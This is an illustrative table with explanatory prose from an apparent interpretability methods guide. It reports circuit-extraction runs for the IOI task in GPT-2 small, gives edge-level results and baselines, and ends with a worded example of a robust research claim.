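| Item | Illustrative entry for IOI |
|---|---|
| Model and task | GPT-2 small; IOI with two templates, one for each order of the names |
| Data | 1,000 prompts per run; corrupted prompts use three unrelated names; code and prompts published |
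| Graph | 32,491 edges, with separate query, key and value inputs |
| Extraction | EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, 400 edges per circuit, ties broken at random |
| Settings varied | 2 methods × 2 replacement signals (corrupted prompt, mean) × 15 samples of prompts = 60 runs |
| Standard for a good circuit | Faithfulness of 0.9 to 1.1 on new prompts, with KL divergence below 0.2 |
| Discarded runs | 8 of 60; by group of settings: 0, 1, 3 and 4 of 15 |
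| Overlap | Mean Jaccard index of 0.60 within a group of settings and 0.35 between groups; 0.006 expected by chance |
| In all 52 circuits | Head 9.9 → output |
| Substitutes | 7.9 → query of 9.9 in 30 circuits, 8.10 → query of 9.9 in 35, at least one of the two in all 52 |
| Random baseline | About 3 in 10,000 random 400-edge circuits fit this description |
| Test in the full model | Logit difference falls by less than 0.2 without either substitute edge, and by 1.4 without both |
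| Control | Removing both edges doesn't affect subject-verb agreement |
| Not tested | Other templates, other models, circuits of other sizes |

This example describes edges instead of heads because of the random baseline. Head 9.9 has 430 of the model's edges, so a random selection of 400 edges would include about five of them. The statement "Head 9.9 is in the circuit" would therefore also be true of nearly all random circuits.

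With these results, the researcher could write: "In GPT-2 small, on two IOI templates, 52 of 60 runs produced a circuit that met our standard. All 52 circuits contain the edge from head 9.9 to the output and an edge into that head's query from head 7.9, head 8.10 or both. The full model works with either one of those query edges removed, but much less well with both removed." This statement would remain true if another run chose 8.10 instead of 7.9, but a single circuit that met the standard with neither query edge would refute it.
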